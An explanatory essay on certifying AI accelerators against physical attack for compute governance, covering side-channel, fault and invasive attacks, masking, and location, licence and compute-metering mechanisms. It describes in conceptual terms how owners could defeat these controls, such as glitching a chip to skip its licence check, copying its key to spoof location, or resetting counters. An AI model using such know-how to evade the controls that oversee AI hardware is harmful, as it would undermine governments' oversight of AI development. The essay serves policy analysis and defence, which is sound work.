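# Certifying Hardware as Secure Against Physical Attack, and Its Use in Compute Governance

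## Physical attacks, tamper protection and certificates

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models require (Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known). A government can count these chips, restrict their sale or make their owners report on their use. Some proposals would also build rules into the chip itself, so that an accelerator would measure its own work, give evidence of its location or stop working without a permit. But the chip would then sit in a building that belongs to the party it constrains, which could unplug it, open it and take measurements from it for months. A party that has bought a thousand chips can also ruin a few without much loss.

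Hardware security deals with chips in this position and is much older than AI accelerators. Bank cards, pay-television decoders and printer cartridges all contain a chip that has to keep a secret or enforce a rule against the person holding it. In *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) wrote that the critical question was whether an opponent could get unsupervised access to the device. Their example was a safe-like box in which banks computed customers' PINs. A service engineer could have disabled its alarm on one visit and taken the cryptographic keys on the next. Banks did not worry much about this because they kept the box in a watched computer room and controlled the visits. Nobody supervises an accelerator's owner in this way unless a law or treaty requires inspections.

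### An accelerator that needs a licence

An accelerator can be designed to work only while it holds a licence for a certain amount of computation. The authority that issues licences has a pair of cryptographic keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It signs licences with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. The manufacturer writes the public key into the chip's permanent memory. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a fresh random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority sends back a signed message containing that number and a new allowance. The chip checks the signature and also the number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old message, then tops up a counter that falls as it computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by James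 Petrie that works roughly like this, with thousands of small licence-checking blocks spread across the chip.

So far the chip holds no secret. The owner may read the public key, but must not be able to replace it, reset the counter or remove the check. The obvious way to remove the check is to load different firmware (the chip's built-in control software), and secure boot exists to prevent that. A small program in permanent memory runs first at power-on. It verifies the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of software before starting it, and that piece does the same for the one after. Nothing verifies the first program, which belongs, with the public key and the random number generator, to the root of trust, the part of the device that the other security checks depend on. Verbauwhede (2021), in *Hardware Security Knowledge Area*, cites a definition in which the designer relies on a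 root of trust without being able to verify explicitly that it deserves that trust.

An authority can use attestation to check that a particular accelerator exists and runs approved firmware. The manufacturer gives each chip its own private key, which must stay secret. On request, the chip signs a statement containing its identity and a digital fingerprint of its firmware, and the authority compares both with its records. Anyone who extracts the key can sign the same statement on a laptop while the chip runs different firmware.

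### Three families of physical attack

In a side-channel attack, the attacker only measures a chip's computing time, current draw and radio emissions, which vary slightly with the data being processed. These measurements can reveal a secret, usually a key. The attacker needs access to the power supply or a probe close to the chip. According to Verbauwhede, differential power analysis, a common method, needs from a few tens of recordings for an unprotected device to millions for a protected one. On the licence accelerator, a successful attack could reveal the chip's own attestation key, but it would not let the attacker issue licences, because the authority's signing key never enters the chip.

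A cheaper design that put the same secret in every chip would lose that advantage. Pay-television companies often put one universal key in all their subscriber cards, and a pirate who extracted it could mass-produce counterfeits. In *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson contrasts this with the bank card, where a successful attack exposes a single account. Engineers call the pay-television attack a class break because, once developed, it works cheaply on every device of the same type.

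Fault injection is more intrusive. The attacker disturbs the chip while it runs, by briefly interfering with its power supply or clock signal, heating or cooling it, or shining a laser on it, in the hope of causing a useful error. Often the error makes the chip skip a check. Anderson and Kuhn noted that corrupting a single instruction can defeat a password or access-right check, and the licence accelerator has such an instruction, which acts on the result of the signature check. They also knew of a smartcard whose random number generator produced almost all ones when the supply voltage dropped slightly. An accelerator with that weakness would repeat its "fresh" number and accept an old licence as new. Faults can also reveal keys. With RSA, a widely used signature method, an attacker can calculate the private key from one correct and one faulty signature made by a certain kind of implementation.

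In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and reads or alters the circuit itself. This can yield more than any other kind of attack, including stored keys, the chip's design, or a permanent change such as a disconnected licence check. In 1996 a focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip, cost several million dollars, though pay-television pirates could already rent time on one. By 2020 the rent was about a hundred dollars an hour, according to Anderson. The work still takes skill, and some of the methods destroy the chip. Destroying the chip matters a great deal if every chip has a different key, because the attacker then loses an accelerator for each chip identity obtained.

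Most of the published prices are for smartcards and do not apply directly to AI chips. Commercial laboratories charged about thirty cents a gate for reverse engineering, or $30,000 for a typical card with 100,000 gates, whereas Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors. However, an attacker would only need to find the security logic, not reconstruct the whole chip. Anderson notes that this logic can be hidden among the billions of other transistors in a large chip, but also that transistors give off faint light as they switch, so an attacker who records the light while the chip does its cryptography can learn where the logic is.

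The families partly overlap. In 2002 Anderson and his Cambridge colleague Sergei Skorobogatov caused faults in selected transistors with a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope. They had to remove the packaging but left the protective layer over the circuit intact, and called this kind of attack semi-invasive. Some side-channel and fault attacks need no physical access. Spectre, which exploits timing differences inside processors, and Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells, both run as ordinary software.

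### Vaults, seals and alarms

A tamper-resistant device makes physical interference difficult or costly, as a bank vault does. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, gave the thick steel case of a cash machine as the typical example, but added that thieves had recently started dragging the machines away with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. Resistance alone also doesn't alert the owner to a break-in, so an owner may never find out about an intruder who works neatly and replaces whatever he removed.

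A tamper-evident device leaves traces of interference that an inspector can find. Examples include the seal on a medicine bottle and white paint that turns red when scratched. Tamper evidence does not prevent interference, and it is useful only if someone inspects the device.

A tamper-responsive device detects interference and reacts, usually by erasing its keys. On the licence accelerator, this would remove the attestation key, so the authority would no longer recognise the chip and would send no further licences. The chip might still compute, however, if the intruder could get round the licence check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore suggests that its proposed enclosure for AI chips could also respond to intrusion by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the accelerator.

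If a device destroys itself when its alarm goes off, a false alarm ruins a working device. The classic example is an alarm triggered by cold. Below about −20 °C, some kinds of memory keep their contents for several seconds after the power goes, so an attacker might freeze a device, cut the power and get to the memory before the keys fade. Designers responded with temperature sensors that erase the keys. But an aircraft hold can reach −40 °C, which is cold enough to set off such a sensor during shipping, and Anderson reports buying security modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

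Weingart advised combining the methods. If inspections are frequent enough, a tamper-evident layer over a resistant or responsive one may reveal a days-long attack before it is complete. Side-channel attacks need a separate defence because the device works normally throughout, so seals and intrusion sensors do not detect them. Designers have to reduce the information that leaks, for instance with metal shielding and a filtered power supply, or by mixing random values into the computation.

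### Evaluation, certificate and security

A buyer can rarely judge from the outside how well a product resists physical attack, and so relies on an evaluation, in which a laboratory examines the product against stated criteria. A certificate is an authority's confirmation of the result. It does not guarantee that the product will withstand an attack. Evaluation under the Common Criteria, the international standard that laboratories use for smartcards and many other products, provides only a judgement on "particular security properties, to a certain extent or assurance". Verbauwhede notes that a product can pass an evaluation and still have vulnerabilities. Anderson mentions a smartcard with a very high Common Criteria rating that applied only to its operating system, while the chip underneath had no real defence against an attacker with fine probes.

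The vendor starts the process by engaging an accredited laboratory and giving it the product and supporting documents. The vendor is typically also the sponsor, which TrustCB's *Terms and Definitions* defines as the party that pays for the certification and acquires the right to use the certificate. The laboratory examines the product and reports to the certifying authority, which oversees the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. CC Users Forum's *What is the CC evaluation process?* explains that the vendor can correct problems during the evaluation, so the laboratory's findings may lead to improvements in the product. In Germany, the certifying authority is the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), whose certification reports include a description of the product, details of the evaluation and explanatory notes for the user.

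A bank that uses a certified device has good reason to follow such notes, because the keys inside are its own. The operator of a licence accelerator, however, is the party with a motive to attack it, so a note advising the user to keep the device in a locked room would be addressed to the likely attacker. The regulator or foreign government that relies on the certificate may never see the device.

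### From codebooks to AI chips

Navies used to weight their codebooks so that a crew could throw them overboard before capture, and the Russians printed some of their cipher pads on cellulose nitrate, which burns furiously. These precautions failed when an attack came as a surprise. Builders of cipher machines therefore began to automate the destruction of keys, and in some models opening the case erased the key settings. People with legitimate access could also steal keys. The Walker family sold US Navy key material to the Russians for more than twenty years. Afterwards, engineers paid more attention to keys in transit and aimed to make a stolen key worthless to a buyer.

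Banks had a similar worry about their own staff. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla proposed a sealed box to manage customers' PINs, and his idea grew into the hardware security module, a small computer in a metal case with its own key memory. Early models had switches on the lid that cut power to this memory. IBM's 4758, the leading product of the early 2000s, had a sensing membrane around its core and was the first commercial device to reach the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules.

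Smartcards moved the secret from a guarded room to a card the customer carried. In 1986 Anderson, then working as a banker, asked a salesman why the cards were secure and was told that the machinery for making them cost $20 million. Industry executives later told him that until about 1995 no customer would pay for serious protection. Satellite television changed that. In 1993 the British satellite broadcasts of *Star Trek*, which viewers across Europe had watched for years, were encrypted, and Germans could not buy a subscription. Many computer science students began trying to break the cards. Manufacturers added metal shields over the circuits from 1995. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced differential power analysis, an attack to which every smartcard on the market was highly vulnerable.

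There is an early precedent for a government rule inside a chip. The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993: it would encrypt its owner's messages while leaving the FBI able to decrypt them. Matt Blaze soon found that a checksum in the protocol was only 16 bits long, so that a user could try keys until one produced a valid-looking message that told the government nothing. He never had to open the chip. (According to Anderson and Kuhn, at least one US chipmaker did reverse engineer it shortly after the launch.)

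Compute governance turned to hardware because computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Ansari gives three reasons: large training runs need facilities that consume a lot of electricity, governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. But export controls do not show where a chip goes after its sale. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, in March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a bill that would require location verification for advanced AI chips, and the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of them to China. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use, in which hardware could take the place of an inspector between rival states. Such states might want to limit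 dangerous AI development together, but each would need to check on the other without exposing its own secrets, and no inspector exists whom both would trust.

Some of the parts already exist. Chipmakers developed confidential computing because commercial customers wanted protection for their models and data. This set of processor features, now also found on GPUs, shields a workload from the machine's operator and can provide attestation. Enforcement is much further off, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes most of it as policy proposals that nobody could yet build. Petrie and colleagues want an enclosure that resists even a determined state, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, suggests that the processor inside could go through a certification like the one for hardware security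 modules. Ansari argues for a less demanding approach, tamper-evident hardware with inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material.

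## Why engineers hesitate to say that a chip is secure

Petrie and colleagues hope for an enclosure that resists a determined state, but hardware engineers seldom promise anything close to that. Andrew Huang, a hardware designer known as bunnie, calls tamper resistance "a largely unsolved problem" in bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*. He was writing about a secure mobile device that he had helped design and wanted people to buy. Engineers have several reasons for this caution, some better than others, and one or two would apply even to an unbreakable chip.

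### A list that never closes

A chip is secure in the unlimited sense if no attack on it exists. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that no observation can establish this. A successful attack shows that the chip was insecure, but ten years without one could mean either that the chip is strong or that nobody able to break it has tried yet.

New kinds of attack also keep turning up. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner (2003), in *Private Circuits*, listed the channels through which devices had already leaked information, including power consumption, computing time, magnetic fields, reflected light and the noise of rotor cipher machines. They advised anyone who knows of three or four such weaknesses to assume that there is another. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues (2025), in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*, found the same pattern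 in AI hardware, where each defence counters one known attack and gives little assurance against attacks discovered after the chip is in use.

However, engineers vouch for bridges even though nobody can observe that a bridge will never fall down. Chips differ mainly in having attackers who look for ways to make them fail. Herley also showed that observation can't refute a claim that something is insecure. Suppose an expert says that any chip without a metal shield is insecure. To refute this, someone would have to observe that an unshielded chip is secure, which is impossible. New attacks therefore keep adding countermeasures to the list of requirements, and no evidence ever removes one. An engineer who refuses to call anything secure can't be proved wrong, so a regulator learns little about a particular chip from the refusal.

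### Old chips, new tools and closed designs

A flaw in a circuit, unlike one in software, cannot be corrected in chips already sold. Huang's device uses a Xilinx chip, and in 2020 researchers broke that chip's encryption in a way that no update can repair. His team tried the researchers' proposed workaround and found several easy ways to bypass it. He concluded that the device's tamper resistance was now only as strong as the glue over two of its parts.

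Some flaws are in firmware, which manufacturers can correct if they have provided a way to update it. In another post at bunnie studios, Huang writes that makers of secure elements, the small chips that protect keys in bank cards and phones, have typically not provided one, and that his suggestion of an updatable secure element was surprisingly controversial. An accelerator could accept updates, but they could not change the first program it runs, which is stored in permanent memory, or the circuits that run that program. Both are part of the root of trust.

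Attackers, meanwhile, get better equipment. Huang estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of instruments and well-trained technicians has a good chance of recovering a key from virtually any permanent memory. Most of the difficulty is in finding the key's location on the chip. Once someone has found it for a particular model, extracting the key from each further chip takes days and costs tens of thousands of dollars. Because the price of attacks is falling, any assurance about a chip's security should be time-limited. This year's accelerator isn't necessarily weak, though, since new chips have smaller circuits and an attack that works on an old chip may not work on a new one.

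Outsiders could reduce the uncertainty by testing, but chipmakers disclose the details of security chips only under non-disclosure agreements. Huang's explanation is that a chipmaker could face tens of millions of dollars in recalls and damages if someone traced a flaw to its design, while a cardholder might lose the contents of a bank account. Flashbots' *Physically Secure Hardware*, a list of research problems from a cryptocurrency organisation that needs secure processors, describes many marketing claims for countermeasures and "little certainty as to which work in practice". Secrecy hides weaknesses, but it also prevents a manufacturer with an excellent design from showing outsiders why it is excellent.

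Huang does think secrecy works for the armed forces. They track every unit, would rather destroy a secret than let an enemy read it, and can gain a lot from a few weeks' delay. The first two points also apply to governed accelerators, because an authority could register every chip and would want a threatened key erased. But a potential attacker can buy thousands of these chips and study them for years, so a few weeks' delay is much less valuable.

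Engineers may also hesitate because they want to avoid blame. An engineer who declares a chip secure will look foolish, or worse, if someone breaks it, but risks very little by saying that nothing is secure. This explanation is plausible but not based on measurements. If it is right, engineers would hesitate to call even a strong chip secure.

### What a proof leaves out

Software seems to avoid the problem of the endless list. A program is a text with exact rules, so engineers can prove mathematically that it behaves as specified, a method called formal verification. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, relied on this method in a talk, Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*. He cited HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as a demonstration that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs. He said that if attacker and defender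 are both as capable as they can be, "the defender just wins". He called securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks "less clearly possible".

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system, which keeps other programs separate from one another). *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. The proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, and seL4's developers say, with some justification, that no earlier operating-system kernel had reached this degree of assurance.

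seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the proofs depend on. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the ARM version) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The hardware must work as the model predicts, which means that nobody has tampered with it and that it is running within its operating conditions. Someone who injects a fault by lowering the supply voltage breaks that assumption. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can travel, and the developers say they know it doesn't.

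Spectre used timing, one of the missing channels. Böhme counts it as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee, while the developers say that the proof never covered timing and remains valid. These views are compatible because the proof is about a formal model, which can leave out behavior that an attack exploits on a real machine. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain this at length in *BP*. Their other example is Rowhammer, which breaks a typical model's assumption that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. The computer may then be compromised even though the theorem still holds. The public tends to miss this distinction. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free".

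Dalrymple set aside physical and supply-chain attacks, so most of this doesn't contradict him. Spectre is harder to reconcile with his argument because it runs as ordinary software. Böhme goes much further, holding that we must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. Even if Dalrymple is right about software, his argument doesn't carry over to a chip in the attacker's hands. A proof lets us rely on a short list of assumptions instead of thousands of lines of suspect code. One of those assumptions is that the hardware is intact. Few people can tamper with the hardware in a guarded server, but the owner of an accelerator can tamper with the chip directly.

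Engineers can verify a chip's design too, but the design describes logic, while the manufactured chip also gives off heat and light, takes time over each step, and malfunctions at the wrong voltage. Islam and colleagues note that a tool that checks a design for vulnerability to fault injection needs a specification of the fault technique, so it may miss an entirely new one. Tests on the finished chip run at its normal operating speed but show little of what happens inside it.

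### Hiding one bit

Cryptographers have tried to account for physical attacks in their security proofs. Ishai and colleagues assumed a limit on how much an attacker could learn at a time, rather than listing the ways a chip might leak. In their probing model, the attacker picks any *t* wires of the circuit and reads what they carry during one clock cycle, a single tick of the signal that paces the chip, and may choose different wires for the next cycle. The proof does not depend on whether the attacker reads the wires with a needle or by some method nobody has thought of yet.

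The defence is called masking. Suppose a circuit has to keep a bit *x* secret. It draws a random bit *a*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and computes *b* = *a* XOR *x*. (XOR gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.) From then on the circuit works with *a* and *b*, and no wire carries *x* itself.

| *x* | *a* | *b* = *a* XOR *x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
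| 1 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker with one probe can read either *a* or *b*. Each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever *x* is, so neither alone gives any information about *x*, however much computing power the attacker has. An attacker with two probes can read both and calculate *a* XOR *b* = *a* XOR *a* XOR *x* = *x*.

With *n* shares, the circuit draws *n* − 1 random bits as the first shares and computes the last share as the XOR of *x* with all of them. The XOR of all *n* shares is *x*, but any *n* − 1 of them are independent, uniformly random bits. Protection against *t* probes therefore requires at least *t* + 1 shares.

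The circuit also has to compute with the shares without ever bringing them together. It can invert *x* by flipping one share. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, is harder. Suppose *x* is split into *a*₁ and *a*₂, and a second secret *y* into *b*₁ and *b*₂. Then *x* AND *y* is the XOR of four products, *a*₁*b*₁, *a*₁*b*₂, *a*₂*b*₁ and *a*₂*b*₂. If any wire carried *a*₁*b*₂ XOR *a*₂*b*₁, a single probe there would leak information about *x* and *y*, because the value is always 0 when both are 0 and is otherwise equally likely to be 0 or 1. So the circuit draws a fresh random bit *z* and computes (*z* XOR *a*₁*b*₂) XOR *a*₂*b*₁, in that order, so that *z* hides each intermediate result. It XORs the result with *a*₂*b*₂ to get one share of the output. The other share is *a*₁*b*₁ XOR *z*, so *z* cancels out when the two shares are combined.

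Ishai and colleagues generalised this to any circuit and any *t*. They proved it secure by showing that someone who did not know the secrets could produce everything the attacker reads, using only random bits. Their basic scheme uses 2*t* + 1 shares because a single wire can carry a product like *a*₁*b*₂, which involves shares numbered 1 and 2, and both have to be accounted for in the proof. A small modification reduces this to *t* + 1 shares. The number of gates grows with the square of *t*, and in the basic scheme one AND gate needs 9 products to withstand one probe and 121 to withstand five.

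### Where real chips break the assumptions

The argument depends on *a* being random. In the smartcard whose generator produced almost all ones at a low voltage, *a* would nearly always have been 1. *b* would then have been the opposite of *x*, so a single probe on *b* would have been enough to learn *x*.

The model also assumes that each wire carries one value per cycle. In a real chip, signals arrive at slightly different times, so a wire can flip back and forth before it settles. These flips are called glitches. In the AND gate above, *a*₁*b*₂ and *a*₂*b*₁ may be combined before *z* arrives. *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) uses an extended, worst-case model in which a probe reveals every value feeding into a wire, back to the last register (a storage cell that holds its value until the next tick). If the shares come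 straight from registers, a single probe on the final XOR then reveals both *a*₁ and *a*₂, and therefore *x*. Changes from one cycle to the next also leak information, according to *aLEAKator* (2025). If a wire carries *a* and then *b*, the power it draws depends on whether its value changed, which is again *a* XOR *b*.

Theorists have dealt fairly well with glitches and transitions by including them in the model and designing masking schemes that tolerate them. Flashbots still asks for more validation on manufactured chips, and evaluation laboratories measure leakage from the finished device for the same reason.

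The limit of *t* probes is harder to defend. Ishai and colleagues justified it on the grounds that a probing station with five needles is much more expensive than one with a single needle. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most advanced station on the market in 2020 had eight. Krachenfels and colleagues instead used a laser technique that chipmakers developed to examine faulty chips. They read the state of a circuit's registers in one go and recovered complete encryption keys from masked circuits. Each additional share multiplies the number of recordings an attacker needs when using ordinary power measurements, but with the laser, an attacker who knew where the registers were just had one more thing to read. The experiment shows that *t* depends on what equipment laboratories can buy. It doesn't show that anyone could do this to an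 H100, because it required physical possession of the chip and specialised equipment, and the chip was of a 60-nanometre generation, much coarser than current accelerators.

Finally, the attacker in this model can only read wires. *Private Circuits II*, by Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, extends the approach to an attacker who can alter any number of them, but its aim is still to protect a secret. The accelerator's licence check involves no secret. The owner wants to change the check's answer, and a proof of secrecy doesn't rule that out.

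### The optimists' case

Dalrymple still believes that physical protection is achievable. A chip occupies a bounded volume, so anything an intruder sends in and any information that comes out must cross its surface, and signals weaken with distance. He argues that it should therefore be possible to surround the processor with a barrier that senses every kind of intrusion and generates noise to drown out every kind of leak. The device would disable itself if the sensors detected tampering.

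This is a good reply to the problem of the open-ended list, because the possible crossings of one surface make a much shorter list than all possible attacks. But Dalrymple still says that one should be able to enumerate the ways of extracting information, and past lists of side channels have repeatedly proved incomplete. The surface can't be sealed, since an accelerator must take in power and data and get rid of its heat, and distance gives little protection against an owner who can put an instrument right up against the barrier. Dalrymple shows that no law of physics obviously forbids such a device, but he says that the six smaller problems into which he divides the task are not all solved. The enclosure designs that try to solve them need to be judged on their own tests.

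Other optimists would omit the barrier and put the check on the same silicon as the accelerator's main circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of independent licence-checking blocks, so that an attacker gains nothing by disabling just one. A weakness shared by all the blocks could still defeat them together, so the paper suggests adding blocks of different designs.

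In *All of Yonatan Cale's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts from the forum LessWrong, Cale wrote that he had heard that changing a chip's logic without breaking the chip might be so hard that even a nation state would try something else. He heard this from someone who had built chips at Apple, someone from Intel and a third person with a wide knowledge of security. Cale gave their view some weight because engineers so rarely guess that a thing they work on is secure.

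That argument has some merit, since an engineer gains little by saying that a chip is secure, but it is still very weak evidence. The informants are anonymous, their opinion is second-hand and hedged, and nobody recorded which attacks or budgets they had in mind. Another participant supported them by arguing that training a frontier model takes so many chips that an attacker would have to alter more than ten thousand without damaging them. He added that he was reasoning from general principle, not specific knowledge. A third disagreed, saying that altering one chip would probably cost less than $1,000 in rented machine time and that there are easier attacks that leave the logic alone. That figure excludes the work of finding out what to change and the chips ruined along the way. Cale also posted an answer from the chatbot Claude about the physical limits on such alterations. The reply disputing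 it used a measurement that also came from Claude, and the two answers disagreed about the manufacturing process of an H100. Someone could settle much of this by attempting the alterations on a modern chip and publishing the success rate and the cost.

### Promises and claims

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three meanings of "secure". A system may withstand the attacks that people actually carry out over a fixed period, every possible attack, or every attack feasible for an opponent with specified abilities. They suspect that non-experts hear the second meaning, while many academics intend the third. Most of the engineers' reasons for hesitating are reasons not to promise that a chip will withstand every possible attack.

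The third can be tested. A manufacturer might claim that five specialists with a given set of instruments, twenty sample chips and six months will not extract an attestation key. An independent team can try. If it succeeds, the claim is false, and everyone learns this before a treaty depends on it. If it fails, a better team might still succeed, but the regulator has evidence about this chip that no general statement about security could provide. Herley similarly argues that one can observe whether a system meets its design goals, and that an attack outside the listed goals shows that the list was too short.

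Huang makes this kind of claim about his own device. He writes that if it still works and its seals are intact, probably nobody has tampered with it. He adds that if someone steals or confiscates it, the owner should assume that a well-prepared adversary could extract its secrets within a few hours. He could be that specific partly because researchers had already spent years taking apart the chip he chose. He preferred its known flaws to the unknown flaws of a chip that nobody had studied.

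## Stating what the hardware must protect, and from whom

Huang specified an attacker, a length of time and a result in the claim about his own device. Claims about AI chips are usually vaguer. ASF and GeoComply, in *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, describe the private key inside an advanced chip as "unextractable". Petrie was more careful in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, where he said that Nvidia's key is on the chip, very small and "difficult to remove". A laboratory could test neither statement, because "unextractable" rules out success by any attacker, now or in the future, and Petrie did not specify who would find removal difficult.

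To make "tamper-proof" testable, someone has to specify which asset the hardware protects, who the attacker is, what access they have, how long they get, how many devices they must defeat and what counts as failure. The number of devices, which is easy to forget, depends on the attacker's goal. Someone stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) may need to break into only one machine, but someone training a large model without a licence has to defeat the licence check on thousands.

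The assets depend on the governance mechanism. In April 2026, Ansari sorted twenty mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rated each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The five discussed here need a chip that resists its owner, unlike the deployable ones, such as billing records, electricity meters, export controls and inspections. Ansari rates only one of the five, location checks in software, as near-term, and thinks the other four need research and development, at least in versions that could withstand a determined attacker. These ratings mostly describe how close a mechanism is to working at all, so a near-term mechanism may still be easy to cheat.

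### Location from signal delay

A location check starts with a server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its identity key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. If the round trip takes a time *T* and signals travel at a speed of at most *v*, the chip's distance *d* from the landmark satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* / 2.

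Suppose the answer arrives after a round trip of 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so the chip is at most 900 km away. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 km per millisecond, which lowers the limit to 600 km.

Ordinary internet connections are much slower than that. The forum essay *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses a delay of 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, so an honest chip only 100 km away needs the full 6 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler with a direct fibre line could produce the same reading from 600 km. The regulator therefore has to assume the larger distance, and needs landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be. A slow answer does not establish a chip's location, because anyone can add delay.

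Using several landmarks narrows down the chip's possible location, since the chip must lie within the permitted distance of each. In a test in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the measured times ruled out nine of eleven false locations and were consistent with the true one. The method also assumes that the landmarks' recorded positions are correct. In the test, one of the 169 measuring stations that responded reported a physically impossible time because its registered location was wrong.

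The method is cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, estimate $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is still small compared with a chipmaker's profits. They report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. The method can't track chips in transit, because a chip has to be installed and connected before it can respond.

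All of these measurements give the distance to whatever device signs the answer. If an attacker copies the key into a small computer near the landmark, it can answer while the accelerator runs on another continent. The measurements therefore depend on the physical assumption that the key exists only inside the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to avoid this assumption by recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. They identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly, but only in small-scale tests.

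### Licences that run out

The licence accelerator requests a new allowance by sending the authority a fresh random number. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a variant in which the owner can load licences in advance. Each licence contains the chip's identity number, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, which in his example is 10¹⁵, or about a week's work at 1.7 gigahertz. When the chip starts up or uses up its allowance, it checks for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature and a higher serial number than any it has used. It records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and counts them down as it runs, stopping at zero.

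An owner who can change the chip's identity number can use one licence on thousands of chips, and one who can rewrite the record of used serial numbers can reuse a licence forever. Signing the record doesn't prevent this, because the owner can save an old signed copy and put it back. Petrie therefore suggests storing the record in fuses, which the chip can blow but not restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses, so each licence would have to last longer. If the chip has no suitable memory, he would go back to the random number. The hardware would then have to protect the random number generator instead of the record.

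Another weakness of counting cycles is that an idle chip keeps its allowance, so an owner could save up licences and go on computing after the authority stopped issuing them. Expiry dates would prevent this, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot stop or set back.

Petrie thought a simple version might reach existing H100s as a firmware update within a year, though he acknowledged that the system would remain open to physical attacks. According to Nvidia's documentation, these chips have secure boot and rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading older firmware that lacks the licence check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the H100's rollback protection "likely not sufficiently secure" and says new chips could be necessary. Petrie was writing about export controls and the later study about treaties between states,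 which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Counting operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari notes that no jurisdiction has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. A meter on the chip could provide one, but a large training run uses thousands of accelerators, so their counts have to be combined.

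*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, explains why a running total would count some operations twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B's total is 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations. Petrie and Aarne propose that each accelerator keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data. When new data arrives, the accelerator compares the incoming list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each entry. A's list then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list for a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

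A developer could still stop a run just below the limit, export the half-trained model and bring it back as "new data" with its operation count reset to zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the hardware could accept it only after a delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ this way would take more than two years.

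The meter depends on a counter that registers all the work the chip does and that the owner can't reset. H100s already have counters for operations and memory traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

### Attesting a workload

Attestation can cover the work a chip does as well as its firmware. In the method Petrie and Aarne describe, hardware keys in the processor and the accelerator sign a record of the initial software. They also sign a temporary key, which then signs any code or data the developer loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check them against the signatures. The physical assumptions are that nobody has extracted the hardware keys and that the chip executed what it loaded. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its confidential computing could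 withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

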